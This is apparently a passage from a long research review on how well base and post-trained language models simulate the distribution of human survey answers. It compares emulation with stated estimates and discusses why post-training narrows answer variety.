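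A question with an entropy of 0.8 can still have a clear majority answer. With two options, that entropy corresponds to a 76/24 split, and with four, a 60/20/10/10 split comes close to it. Post-training can therefore make a model worse at predicting answers even on questions where most people choose the same option.

The correlation between entropy and the gain was −0.94, but that is for averages over many questions. Individual questions vary much more. In a regression on single questions, the dataset, the model and the entropy of people's answers together explained only 17% of the variation in TVD. In the same regression, when entropy rises by 0.1, TVD falls by about 0.025 for base models and rises by about 0.010 for post-trained ones.

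### How much of the pattern could come from even answers

The earlier objection about even answers also applies here. Suppose a base model always splits its answers evenly, which gives an average TVD of 0.25 from people across the dataset, and its post-trained version has a TVD of 0.26 on every question. The table shows the gain from replacing the even split with the post-trained model.

| People's answers | Normalized entropy | TVD of even split | Gain in score |
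|---|---|---|---|
| 90/10 | 0.47 | 0.40 | +56 |
| 76/24 | 0.80 | 0.26 | 0 |
| 55/45 | 0.99 | 0.05 | −84 |

The gain falls and turns negative at an entropy of 0.8, as in SimBench, although this post-trained model is equally accurate on all three questions. An error of 0.26 is also realistic, because the average TVD of the 13 post-trained models ranged from 0.23 to 0.42 on the questions about whole populations.

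But evenly spread answers probably don't explain the whole pattern. As entropy rises from 0 to 1, the TVD of an even split falls by 0.5 on a two-option question and by more when there are more options. The base models' TVD fell by only about 0.25, so their answers were not simply evenly spread. Twelve of the 13 base models also scored above zero, though Llama 3.1 70B only barely did.

The post-trained models' errors grew as people disagreed more. This is better evidence that post-trained models handle disagreement poorly than the crossover at 0.8 is, because the crossover depends partly on how flat the base models' answers are.

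### Letter probabilities and stated percentages

Another problem with the comparison is that Hu and colleagues read the base models' answers from the probabilities of the option letters, but asked post-trained models to estimate what percentage of the group would choose each option. Any difference between the two versions of a model therefore combines the effects of post-training and the difference in method.

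Hu and colleagues tried both stated percentages and letter probabilities on several post-trained models, and stated percentages gave a better score every time. With letter probabilities, many of these models scored far below zero, while base models did reasonably well. The post-trained models' high scores from stated percentages therefore show that they can describe a population's answers, but not that their own answers vary as people's do.

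*BehaviorBench* (2026) also found that most general-purpose models matched people more closely when they stated a distribution than when researchers sampled individual answers. Models that ranked high under one method tended to rank high under the other.

Using the best method for each type of model makes sense for researchers who want the most accurate simulation. To isolate the effect of post-training, they would also have to ask base models for percentages, which Hu and colleagues did not do. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) later asked both types of model for percentages.

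OLMo 2 allows a partly cleaner comparison because its developers published the model after each stage of post-training, but only the base scores in this table come from letter probabilities.

| Model | Base | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 2.6 | −11.4 | −19.6 | −21.4 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 13.8 | −20.5 | 9.4 | 9.6 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 15.9 | 11.3 | 19.8 | 18.3 |

The drop in score after SFT could come from the change of method, but the changes after later training stages could not. DPO raised the score by 30 points in the 13-billion-parameter model and by 8.5 in the largest, but lowered it by 8 in the smallest. RLVR made little difference. Preference training therefore doesn't always make a model worse at stating how people answer.

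Post-training may still make a model worse at producing varied answers. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) gave OLMo 2 target distributions and asked it to draw one answer at a time. The average TVD from the target rose from 0.24 in the base model to 0.32 after SFT, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after RLVR.

### Splitting the effect of post-training in two

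Hu and colleagues used mediation analysis to explain why post-training both helps and harms. This method separates the indirect effect, which works through an intermediate quantity (here, the normalized entropy of the model's own answers), from the direct effect.

In the first of two linear regressions, post-training lowered the entropy of the answers by 0.11. In the second, each additional unit of entropy raised the SimBench score by 15.6 points. The product of the unrounded values is an indirect loss of 1.74 points. The second regression also showed a direct gain, with post-trained models scoring 6.46 points higher than base models whose answers had the same entropy. The total effect is 6.46 − 1.74 = 4.72 points.

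Hu and colleagues suggest that the direct gain comes from following instructions better, but they did not measure this. Their analysis assumes that, after its controls, base and post-trained models differ only in their post-training. However, the researchers used letter probabilities for the base models and stated percentages for the post-trained ones, so the 6.46 points include any benefit from stating percentages. The same difference affects the 0.11 drop in entropy, which would probably have been larger if they had used letter probabilities for both.

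Model size is another possible confounder, because the regressions control for the dataset, the model family and the entropy of people's answers, but not for size. SimBench includes Llama 3.1 405B only in its post-trained version and the two smallest Qwen2.5 models only as base models. If the analysis included such unpaired models, some of the benefit of size would be counted as a benefit of post-training. This might be why the regressions' total of 4.72 points is about three times the average rise across the 13 pairs.

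The analysis also assumes that extra entropy helps equally on every question. Changing a model's answer from 90/10 to 70/30 raises its entropy by 0.41, which the regression would count as a 6.4-point gain. That change brings the model closer to people who split 60/40 but further from people who split 95/5. The 1.74-point loss is therefore an average that hides the dependence on human disagreement that Hu and colleagues found. The analysis makes it plausible that post-training has opposing effects, but its estimates of their sizes are unreliable.

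Hu and colleagues conclude that developers need training methods that keep the direct gain without narrowing the answers. Training on human choices is one candidate, since Centaur, a Llama model trained on psychology experiments, kept the base model's strength on questions where people disagree. Another is to mix the weights of a base model and its post-trained version. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) tested this on Gemma 3 models. A larger share of post-trained weights made the model better at following instructions but worse calibrated, though some mixtures combined the two better than a straight line between the original models' scores would predict.

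### Dark traits, conspiracy beliefs and religious groups

The five best models, all post-trained, were most successful on ordinary survey questions about opinions and attitudes. They did worse when they had to predict choices, such as which gamble people would take or whom a self-driving car should save. On three datasets even the best models performed very poorly, often worse than an even split:

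- a test of Machiavellianism, which asks people how far they agree with statements in favour of manipulating others;
- questions about conspiracy theories, such as whether the US government knowingly helped the September 11 attacks to happen;
- ratings of how funny jokes are.

Hu and colleagues think that alignment training may prevent models from simulating people with unusual or socially disapproved views. This could explain the failures on the tests of Machiavellianism and conspiracy beliefs, but it is less obvious why alignment training would affect ratings of jokes. GPT-4.1 is also an exception, scoring 61.9 on a test of right-wing authoritarianism. Researchers would have to compare base and post-trained models on each of these datasets to show that post-training caused the failures.

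Predicting a particular group's answers was harder than predicting a whole population's. When Hu and colleagues compared the two on the same questions, five leading post-trained models scored 1.3 to 4.6 points lower on average for groups. The table shows the average change for different kinds of group.

| Groups defined by | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Religiosity or religious practice | −9.9 |
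| Political affiliation or ideology | −5.0 |
| Religious affiliation | −4.8 |
| Income or social standing | −4.5 |
| Age | −1.5 |
| Gender | −1.2 |

The researchers chose questions on which groups differed most, so the losses are probably smaller on typical questions. Even so, a model that predicts a country's overall answers well may be much less reliable for its most or least religious people.

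### Larger and newer models

Scores rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of model size, for both base and post-trained models. Across eight models, scores also had a correlation of 0.94 with those on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. More reasoning before answering made little difference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell from 40.8 to 39.5 when it could reason at length, and o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, gained 1.2 points from greater reasoning effort.

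*Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2026) confirmed the effect of scale with 85 base models that shared an architecture and a source of training text. More computation in pretraining steadily improved the models' predictions of answers to the World Values Survey and of choices in psychology experiments. In a further test of 35 base models with up to 70 billion parameters, larger models were no better at reproducing some human tendencies, such as risk aversion.

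Claude 3.7 Sonnet still had the top score, 40.8, when Hu and colleagues presented SimBench at a 2026 conference. The published results therefore provide little evidence about the newest models, which are far more capable in general.

A different test suggests that more capable models do not always match people better. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) introduces Chiron, a version of the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B adapted to simulate people. Each model answered as 4,277 individual participants in 15 social science studies. Three frontier models distorted the distribution of answers more than the unadapted Qwen model did, and Chiron's answers came closest to people's.

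The frontier models also exaggerated the effects of the experiments. The study measured these effects with Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the spread within the groups. The average error in *d* was 0.80 for the unadapted Qwen model and between 1.25 and 3.90 for the frontier models. Lost variety could cause this error, because the same difference between groups gives a larger *d* when simulated participants within each group answer too similarly. In one study, all three frontier models gave identical answers within each experimental condition.

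The two results are compatible because the models in the Chiron test had to answer as individuals, while SimBench's best models stated percentages for a whole group. The Chiron test also compares different models rather than a base model with its own post-trained version, so it cannot show whether post-training caused the loss of variety.

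## Two 2026 experiments on sampling opinions and describing them

A language model can supply a population's answers to a survey question in two ways. In emulation, the model answers many times as an individual respondent, and the researcher adds up the answers. In estimation, it states the percentages for the whole population in one reply, as the post-trained models in SimBench did. Two experiments from the summer of 2026 tested both methods and compared base models with their post-trained versions.

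Earlier work found that post-trained models are better at describing opinion than at sampling it. In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) had five post-trained models answer for groups such as Democrats or women. The questions covered US politics, global issues and how likely people were to read certain books. The table gives the average TVD from the group's real answers for three of the models. An even split across the answer options had an average TVD of 0.363.

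| Model | Letter probabilities | Sequence of 30 answers in one reply | Stated distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.550 | 0.278 | 0.229 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.455 | 0.318 | 0.291 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.495 | 0.328 | 0.244 |

Even a perfect model would have some of the error in the middle column, because 30 random draws from a group's own answers differ from the full distribution of those answers by an average TVD of 0.115. The stated distributions are also only modestly accurate. On two of the three sets of questions, GPT-4 had an error of 0.204, compared with 0.250 for crowd workers who guessed other people's answers. Meister and colleagues point out that few people would trust a survey based on such guesses. They tested no base models, so they could not tell whether post-training caused the gap between describing and sampling.

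### Interviews in free text

In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert and colleagues tested three pairs of open models on 59 four-option questions from a 2019 Pew poll about economic inequality. Each model answered for the US public and for six groups: Democrats, Republicans, very liberal people, very conservative people, Protestants and people with high incomes.

For emulation, the researchers did not show the answer options, so the models could not favour a letter or a position. Base models continued the transcript of an interview in which the participant had, for example, just said "I am a Democrat." The researchers instructed post-trained models to answer as a person with that attribute. Each model gave 100 replies per question, and another language model, the judge, matched each reply to one of Pew's options or marked it unusable. The judge agreed with a member of the research team on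 74% of a sample of 200 replies. About four fifths of the base models' replies were usable.

For estimation, the models received the options and gave a percentage for each. The table shows the average TVD and Wasserstein distance from people's answers, in that order. An even split across the options scored 0.271 and 0.582.

| Model | Emulation, base | Emulation, post-trained | Estimation, base | Estimation, post-trained |
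|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.263 / 0.457 | 0.458 / 0.703 | 0.236 / 0.492 | 0.213 / 0.422 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.248 / 0.415 | 0.372 / 0.573 | 0.278 / 0.605 | 0.285 / 0.603 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.274 / 0.443 | 0.427 / 0.643 | 0.223 / 0.460 | 0.185 / 0.347 |

In every pair, the base model was better at emulating every population, on both measures. The post-trained models had the lower TVD at estimation in 14 of the 21 combinations of pair and population, but all three did worse than their base versions at estimating the answers of very conservative people. Claude Opus 4.6, which has no public base version, was the best estimator, with errors of 0.142 and 0.267.

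In the two larger pairs, the post-trained model's stated distribution was closer to people's answers than the base model's emulation. Larger models were better at estimation, but the smallest base model was the best at emulation. A researcher who only needs percentages would therefore do better to ask a large post-trained model for them. Emulation is necessary for research that needs individual replies, such as interview answers to code by hand.

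### Comparison with an even split

When the base models emulated a population, they matched its answers better than an even split did in 20 of 21 comparisons by Wasserstein distance, but in only 11 by TVD. Whether they beat the even split by TVD depended mostly on how lopsided the population's answers were. The base models' TVD stayed between 0.22 and 0.30 for every population, while the even split's ranged from 0.235 for very conservative people to 0.343 for very liberal people. By TVD, all three base models beat the even split for Democrats and very liberal people, and none did for Republicans or very conservative people.

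The Wasserstein result is stronger because the base models' errors tended to fall on neighbouring options. Suppose people split 60/30/10/0 across four ordered options. An even split and a model at 20/70/10/0 both have a TVD of 0.40, but the Wasserstein distance is 1.0 for the even split and 0.4 for the model. The base models therefore roughly showed where opinion lies, but often got the share for each option wrong. The post-trained models' emulation had a higher TVD than the even split for every population.

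The post-trained models' replies were also 8 to 14 times as similar to each other as the base models' replies were, measured by shared pairs of consecutive words. This was true even though the researchers had raised the post-trained models' temperature to 1.5 to encourage variety.

The two kinds of model received different prompts, which could explain part of the gap. The base models received an interview transcript, which suggests one particular person, while the post-trained models were told to write what "a person with the following attribute" would say, which encourages a typical answer. For the general public, the researchers asked for one participant's answer but also for responses reflecting "the full range of American opinion", which no single answer can do. They did not try the interview transcript on the post-trained models.

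### Differences between groups

The researchers also measured how far apart the simulated answers were for each of the 15 pairs among the six groups, and compared these distances with those between the groups' real answers.

The simulated distances between groups averaged about 70% of their real size in the base models and about twice their real size in the post-trained models. If two groups' real answers had a TVD of 0.20, the simulated ones would typically be 0.14 apart in a base model and 0.40 apart in a post-trained one. Some of the base models' distances could come from chance, because with 100 replies per question, even two identical groups would appear up to about 0.1 apart. The base models may therefore shrink real differences to less than 70% of their size.

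The base models also ranked the distances between groups somewhat more accurately. The correlation between simulated and real distances was 0.75, 0.68 and 0.61 in the base models, and 0.54, 0.35 and 0.59 in their post-trained versions. The difference is negligible in the largest pair of models, and the correlations are imprecise because there were only six groups.

### Asking GPT-4o for a 70/30 split

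Jang and colleagues first tested sampling without involving opinions. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a target distribution for its answers and asked for one answer at a time. When the target was 70% A and 30% B, it answered A in all 200 calls. When they swapped the percentages, it answered B in all 200, so the instruction did influence the answer. When the target was half 1s and half 5s, it always answered 1.

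A higher temperature could not have fixed this. For a 70/30 split, the logits of A and B have to differ by ln(0.7 ÷ 0.3), or 0.85. In GPT-4o they differed by 14.75, so the temperature would have to be about 17, and OpenAI allows at most 2. Even at 2, the probability of A would be above 99.9%. Without the instruction, the logits differed by 6.5, so asking for a 70/30 split made GPT-4o favor A more strongly.

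GPT-4o had no such difficulty when asked to write down the probabilities or to list 20 draws in one reply. The TVD of these replies was at most 0.05 across five targets, compared with average errors of 0.43 to 0.52 for eight ways of asking for one answer at a time. This contrast is less impressive because the prompt stated the target, so the model could copy the probabilities. The lists were also not random draws, since their items came in almost the same order every time. The error returned when the researchers asked for a list of one.

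### One hundred simulated respondents against one stated distribution

Survey questions are a better test of description, because the prompt does not contain the answer. The researchers took 100 five-point questions from OpinionQA and had GPT-4o answer each one as 100 different respondents, described by race, sex, age, education, income and party. The average TVD between the combined answers and those of Pew's respondents was 0.46. When GPT-4o instead stated the distribution in a single reply, the average TVD was 0.22.

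The choice of simulated respondents did not cause the gap. When the researchers copied the six characteristics from real people who had answered each question, the simulated respondents' error was still 0.48. Missing information about certain questions does not explain the gap either. On the 25 questions where the stated distribution was least accurate, its error was 0.34, compared with 0.49 for the simulated respondents. Stating the distribution also gave lower errors in three open post-trained models.

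To measure how much the answers varied, the researchers asked the same simulated respondent the same question 50 times. In 57 of 100 cases, GPT-4o gave the same answer every time. Most people would also repeat their answer, but six characteristics describe many people who disagree with each other, and GPT-4o gave nearly all of them the same opinion. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, make the same point about demographic descriptions in general, and suggest describing a person through a long life story or samples of their conversation.

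When a study needs separate answers, Jang and colleagues suggest varying the order of the options and the wording of the question from call to call. This reduced the error from 0.46 to 0.36 and brought the differences between Democrats and Republicans closer to the real ones. Changing only spaces and punctuation had almost no effect. The method uses sensitivity to option order, which distorted the census results, to vary the answers, but they were still much less accurate than a stated distribution.

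### Base models also missed some targets

The survey test covered only post-trained models. To find out whether post-training causes the failure, the researchers ran three pairs of open models on five stated targets. Two of the targets were even splits, one over two options and the other over five. The table gives the TVD for the other three targets and the average for all five. It also shows what a model would score by ignoring the target and choosing evenly among the options.

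| Target | Even choice | Llama 3.1 8B, base → post-trained | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70/30 | 0.20 | 0.15 → 0.02 | 0.03 → 0.30 | 0.08 → 0.30 |
| 40/10/0/10/40 | 0.40 | 0.33 → 0.35 | 0.37 → 0.73 | 0.30 → 0.60 |
| 50/20/10/10/10 | 0.30 | 0.30 → 0.45 | 0.32 → 0.49 | 0.36 → 0.50 |
| Average of all five | 0.18 | 0.19 → 0.34 | 0.20 → 0.45 | 0.20 → 0.54 |

Post-training raised the average error in all three families. The one clear exception on an individual target was Llama 3.1, whose post-trained version matched the 70/30 target almost perfectly. Qwen2.5's average error of 0.54 is what a model would score by always giving the answer most likely under the target.

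However, the base models were not reliable samplers. All three followed the 70/30 target better than an even choice would have, but none did so on the last target in the table, and their averages are no better than the 0.18 for an even choice. As with the census questions, much of the base models' advantage comes from spreading their answers widely. The comparison shows that post-training concentrates a model's answers, but it gives only limited evidence that base models can follow a requested distribution.

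### The rise in error across training stages

On the same five targets, OLMo 2's average error rose at every stage of post-training, from 0.24 in the base model to 0.44 after RLVR. Each stage started from the model produced by the previous one, so the rise doesn't show what DPO or RLVR would do if applied directly to a base model.

Not all further training has this effect. Qwen2.5-Coder is Qwen2.5 pretrained on trillions more tokens, mainly code, without instruction tuning. Its average error was 0.168, slightly below the base model's 0.203.

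In these comparisons, the base models saw three solved examples in plain text, while the post-trained models received a chat format and no examples. The researchers therefore ran another test with the plain-text prompt throughout. They calculated the change that post-training had made to each of a model's weights, and added a multiple of that change, α, to the base model:

new weights = base weights + α × (post-trained weights − base weights)

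An α of 0 gives the base model, 1 gives the post-trained model, and 1.25 exaggerates the effect of post-training. The table gives the average error.

| Model | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B, base to SFT | 0.236 | 0.254 | 0.317 | 0.410 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base to final version | 0.198 | 0.291 | 0.459 | 0.519 |

The error rose with the size of the change, although the prompt stayed the same. This is the study's strongest evidence that the new weights themselves narrow the answers. The final Qwen2.5 model had an error of 0.540 with its usual chat format, so about three quarters of the total increase appeared even without that format.

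Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, found that the training data also affect when variety disappears. They compared three post-trained versions of Olmo 3 7B, measuring variety by how much 16 replies to the same prompt differed in meaning, averaged over 15 tasks. The reasoning version, whose SFT data came from two other reasoning models, lost 62% of the base model's variety during SFT and hardly any more afterwards. The instruction-following version, trained on broader data, lost 38% during SFT, another 23 points during DPO and 5 during RLVR.

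Versions trained with RLVR directly from the base model kept 93% of its variety, so training on checkable answers does not necessarily make a model's replies much more alike across ordinary tasks. Switching off the reasoning model's written reasoning did not restore variety, which again suggests that the loss is in the weights.

Other assistants differ greatly in how far their answers have narrowed. On the same five targets, GPT-4o had an average error of 0.52, and five newer models ranged from 0.29 for GPT-5.4 to 0.47 for Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Sonnet 4.5. When Jang and colleagues asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 47 in all 200 calls, whereas GPT-5.4 gave its most frequent answer, 73, in 11% of its calls.

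### An assistant character or a plain loss of variety

One explanation for these results is that a single assistant character plays every respondent. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, propose that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many kinds of people and fictional characters, and that post-training refines one of them, the helpful assistant. A post-trained model asked to answer as a Republican would then give the assistant's impression of one. *Emulate or Estimate?* adds that this could also explain the good estimates, because a helpful assistant would try to answer a question about public opinion accurately.

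The paper also mentions a simpler explanation, in which post-training reduces the entropy of a model's output without any character playing a part.

The exaggerated differences between groups look like stereotyping by an assistant, but a loss of entropy alone could also produce them. Suppose 60% of one group and 40% of another support a policy. If training raises the probabilities in both distributions to the power 2.5 and renormalizes them, as in the earlier temperature example, support becomes 73% and 27%, and the gap grows from 20 points to 47. If both groups lean the same way, with 80% and 70% support, the same sharpening reduces the gap from 10 points to about 8.

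If post-training only sharpened answer distributions by a fixed power, a single temperature setting would reverse it. Meister and colleagues found that adjusting the temperature lowered the error of GPT-4's letter probabilities from 0.550 to 0.273, almost as low as the error of the distribution it stated, but lowered Llama 3 70B's error only from 0.495 to 0.469. When GPT-4o was given target distributions to match, its answers didn't fit a fixed power either. Restoring a 50/30/20 target would take a temperature of about 7, a 70/30 target about 17, and a 40/30/15/10/5 target more than 55. These figures assume that GPT-4o's base model would have matched the targets, which the smaller base models often failed to do.

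Kang and colleagues compared seven pairs of base and post-trained models at continuing human conversations, and the results provide evidence that post-training does more than reduce variety. In one task, the model plays a traveller with a private list of preferences, and the other speaker opens by asking how the traveller is. The real person and the base model both replied that they were fine. The post-trained model immediately asked for outdoor seating and places that were careful about COVID. If it had only been repeating the most common human reply too often, it would have stopped at the greeting. Volunteering useful information fits an assistant character better, although the post-trained model was also explicitly instructed to simulate a user.

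A coin-flip test by Marks and colleagues also favours the character explanation. They wrote in the user's turn that a coin would decide which of two tasks the assistant had to do, one that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tends to favour and one that it tends to avoid. They then had the model predict how the coin landed. In one example, when heads led to the favoured task, the model gave "heads" a probability of 88% and "tails" 1%. The pattern held across 50 versions, including ones with heads and tails swapped, while Claude's own base model usually stayed near 50%. A general loss of entropy would not make the predicted side depend on the assistant's preferences. But the test did not measure how well a model simulates other people.

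Experiments on metaphors support both explanations. Fortier, Chen and West (*Is Convergence Inevitable?*, 2026) asked base models to complete metaphors about subjects such as time and hope. When the prompt began with "Sure! Happy to help.", 87% of Llama 3.1 8B Base's metaphors about time called it a river. An assistant's tone can therefore narrow a base model's answers without further training. Putting three well-known metaphors in the prompt also narrowed the answers, so the tone isn't necessary for narrowing.

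The researchers then fine-tuned the same base model on about 1,000 examples. Adding one example that called time a river made that metaphor more common in the model's answers, but the model compared time to a sandwich only after the researchers had repeated a sandwich example five to seven times. This fits the idea that post-training mostly sharpens tendencies the base model already has, although the study covered only five subjects and fine-tuned only one small model.

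These results suggest that a uniform loss of entropy is too simple an explanation, at least for some models. The character explanation accounts for more of the results, but most of the evidence for it comes from tasks other than surveys. Both processes could also operate together, with an assistant character changing what the model says and sharpening making it say the same thing more often.

### Experiments that could separate the explanations

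Changing the assistant character inside a model would be a more direct test. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) identifies a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to this character, and moving the activations away from it makes the model behave less like an assistant. Researchers could do this while a post-trained model answers as survey respondents, then separately raise the temperature of the unaltered model until its answers are just as varied.

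If an assistant character is the cause, weakening it should bring the answers closer to people's than the higher temperature does, and should correct the exaggerated differences between groups. If post-training has only reduced entropy, weakening the character should have no advantage over the higher temperature. A negative result would be hard to interpret, though. According to *The Assistant Axis*, a single direction probably doesn't capture the whole character, and some of it may be in the weights without showing up in the activations.

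An easier test could use the existing survey data. Sharpening tends to widen differences between groups on opposite sides of an issue and narrow differences between groups that strongly favour the same side. If post-trained models exaggerate both kinds of difference, sharpening alone is probably not the cause.

A third possibility is to repeat the free-text interviews with the published stages of Olmo 3, using the same transcript for every version. The versions trained directly with RLVR, without SFT on assistant replies, would be especially informative. If they simulated people as well as the base model did but the SFT version did not, the SFT replies would be the likely source of the problem. That result alone would not distinguish between the two explanations, because the same replies could both teach a character and reduce entropy.

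All these tests would need larger base models to show whether the results apply to the most capable systems. The base models in *Emulate or Estimate?* had at most 32 billion parameters, and those that Jang and colleagues tested had 7 or 8 billion. Developers rarely release base models of frontier size, so neither experiment included one. Anthropic used the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in its coin-flip test, so companies could run the survey comparison on their own base models.

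## Projects that chose base models for this reason

Researchers have used base models to simulate voters and survey respondents, to predict choices in psychology experiments and to correct the confidence of post-trained models. Some chose a base model deliberately, while others wanted the largest or most knowledgeable model available. In two of the projects, a post-trained model did about as well as a base model after being trained on survey results.

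### GPT-3 as a sample of voters

In *Out of One, Many* (2022), Argyle, Busby and colleagues simulated respondents to the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of US voters. They used davinci, the largest version of GPT-3, an OpenAI base model from 2020.

They wrote a short first-person description of each real respondent from up to ten survey answers, such as race, age, party, ideology and church attendance. The text ended with a phrase such as "In 2016, I voted for", and they compared the model's probabilities for the two candidates' names. They counted the simulated person as a Republican voter if the Republican's probability was above 50%.

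Argyle and colleagues call the result a silicon sample. It corrects for the fact that some kinds of people write far more internet text than others. Suppose people over 60 make up 30% of voters but write 10% of political text, and 60% of them vote Republican, compared with 40% of everyone else. A model that reproduced the text would put the Republican share at 42%, while the true share is 46%. When the descriptions come from a representative survey, the mix of people is right, and the model only has to predict how each kind of person votes.

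| Election | Republican share, GPT-3 | Republican share, survey | Same vote as the real person | Same vote, independents only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 39.1% | 40.4% | 85% | 59% |
| 2016 | 43.2% | 47.7% | 87% | 62% |
| 2020 | 47.2% | 41.2% | 89% | 53% |

GPT-3's training text ended in 2019, so it could not have learned the 2020 result. But the descriptions included party and ideology, which nearly determine how a strong partisan votes. GPT-3 matched the votes of 97% of strong partisans in all three elections, and predicting that they would vote for their party would probably have done about as well. GPT-3 did little better than chance for independents.

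In another test, GPT-3 listed four words to describe Democrats or Republicans. Readers thought a person had written 61.2% of GPT-3's lists and 61.7% of the lists written by people. Generating GPT-3's lists cost $29.

Argyle and colleagues base their argument on the assumption that a model's text comes from many distributions, one for each kind of person, and that the description in the prompt selects among them. Post-training tends to weaken this property, but they describe davinci by its size, not by its lack of post-training.

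### Life stories written by a base model

Moon, Abdulhai and colleagues (2024) chose base models for *Virtual Personas for Language Models via an Anthology of Backstories* and call instruction-tuned models "completely unsuitable" for their method. These models gave short, evasive and vague answers when asked for a life story. When given one to continue from, they did only positive and helpful things, and their opinions leaned towards those of certain groups, such as liberals.

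The method, called Anthology, replaces the list of traits with a long first-person story. It has four steps:

1. A base model continues a prompt such as "Tell me about yourself" about 10,000 times, at a temperature of 1.
2. The model answers demographic questions after each story. A story may never mention age or income, so the researchers sample several answers and record a probability for each trait.
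3. They match stories to real respondents. The score of a match is the product of the probabilities of the respondent's traits. A story with an 80% chance of an author over 65 and a 50% chance of a Republican author scores 0.4 for a Republican over 65. In the "greedy" version, each respondent gets the highest-scoring story, even if another respondent already has it.
4. The model receives the story and the respondent's traits and answers the survey, with its earlier answers kept in the prompt.

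The table gives the average Wasserstein distance from people's answers in three Pew polls, with six to eight questions from each. The first figure is for the better of two prompts that only list traits, and the second is for greedily matched life stories.

| Model | Food and medicine | Politics | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0.238 → 0.227 | 0.348 → 0.313 | 0.296 → 0.288 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.260 → 0.247 | 0.359 → 0.392 | 0.237 → 0.320 |
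| Two random halves of the real sample | 0.057 | 0.091 | 0.081 |

Life stories reduced Llama's error by 3% to 10%, but helped Mixtral on only one poll. Mixtral did better when the model wrote each story to fit a particular respondent, a variant that beat the lists of traits on two polls. The abstract's improvement of "up to 18%" appears to come from comparing well-matched stories with randomly assigned ones, so it measures the benefit of matching, not of the stories themselves. All the errors in the table are about 2.9 to 4.6 times the difference between two halves of the real sample.

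These results compare ways of prompting base models, so they don't test the claim that post-trained models are unsuitable. Moon and colleagues support that claim with their experience with such models and earlier findings of skewed opinions.

*Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* (2025) builds on this method. It also uses base models, but replaces the single opening question with an interview because the earlier method could not reliably produce longer stories. Another language model reviews the answers. *Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans* (2026) reuses the interview questions to simulate Democrats and Republicans for a study of cooperation.

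### Training a model on survey distributions

A researcher can also train the model on how people answered earlier surveys. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) did this in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, using 3,229 questions from Pew polls and the answers of 22 groups, such as Southerners, Republicans and Muslims. They started from base models because Moon and colleagues had found that these did better.

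The prompt contains a question about which part of the United States the person lives in, the answer "South", and then the survey question with lettered options. The researchers compare the model's probability for each letter with the share of Southerners who chose that option. The training loss is the forward KL divergence, KL(people ‖ model).

If people split 50/30/20 and the model gives 80/10/10, the loss is 0.5 × ln(0.5 ÷ 0.8) + 0.3 × ln(0.3 ÷ 0.1) + 0.2 × ln(0.2 ÷ 0.1), or about 0.23. Training adjusts each option's raw score in proportion to the share of people who chose it minus the model's probability for it. Here those differences are −0.3, +0.2 and +0.1, so the first option's probability falls and the other two rise. The adjustments reach zero only when the model's split is also 50/30/20.

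Training on the share of people who chose each answer uses the prediction loss from pretraining in another form. Showing the model 50 people who chose A, 30 who chose B and 20 who chose C would push its scores in the same directions as training on those shares. In experiments by Suh and colleagues, Llama 2 7B had an error of 0.173 before training. Training on the shares directly reduced it to 0.106, and training on 100 copies of each question, with answers in proportion to people's, reduced it to 0.107. Training on just each group's most common answer reduced it only to 0.163.

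They trained only a small LoRA adapter and tested it on about 500 OpinionQA questions from other Pew polls and 133 questions from the General Social Survey (GSS), which a different organization runs. The table gives the average Wasserstein distance before and after training.

| Model | Pew | GSS |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.173 → 0.106 | 0.206 → 0.121 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.170 → 0.102 | 0.196 → 0.113 |
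| Mistral 7B | 0.153 → 0.096 | 0.187 → 0.115 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.138 → 0.094 | 0.160 → 0.096 |
| Even split | 0.178 | 0.208 |
| Sampling error in the surveys | 0.031 | 0.033 |

Before further training, the Llama 2 base models were hardly more accurate than an even split, which fits the census results. The training closed 47% of the gap between Llama 2 7B's original error and the sampling error.

Training also taught the model to use the group named in the prompt. People's answers differ more between groups whose education levels are further apart. The model's predictions showed this pattern after training but not before, even for education levels that were not in the training data. The error also fell for age groups, although the training data had no groups defined by age.

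More training data would probably help, but slowly. Training on a quarter of the data produced about three quarters of the improvement. Suh and colleagues estimate that 25 times as much data would bring Mistral's error down to 0.07, which is still more than twice the sampling error.

### After training, the starting model matters less

Suh and colleagues gave the chat version of Llama 2 7B the same training. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, applied a very similar method to the World Values Survey. They trained seven models on 150 questions and 46 countries and tested them on other questions, other countries or both. The table gives Wasserstein distances before and after training. The two studies used different questions, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

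| Model and test | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, Pew | 0.173 → 0.106 | 0.308 → 0.109 |
| Llama 2 7B, GSS | 0.206 → 0.121 | 0.383 → 0.148 |
| Llama 3 8B, World Values Survey | 0.101 → 0.075 | 0.136 → 0.067 |

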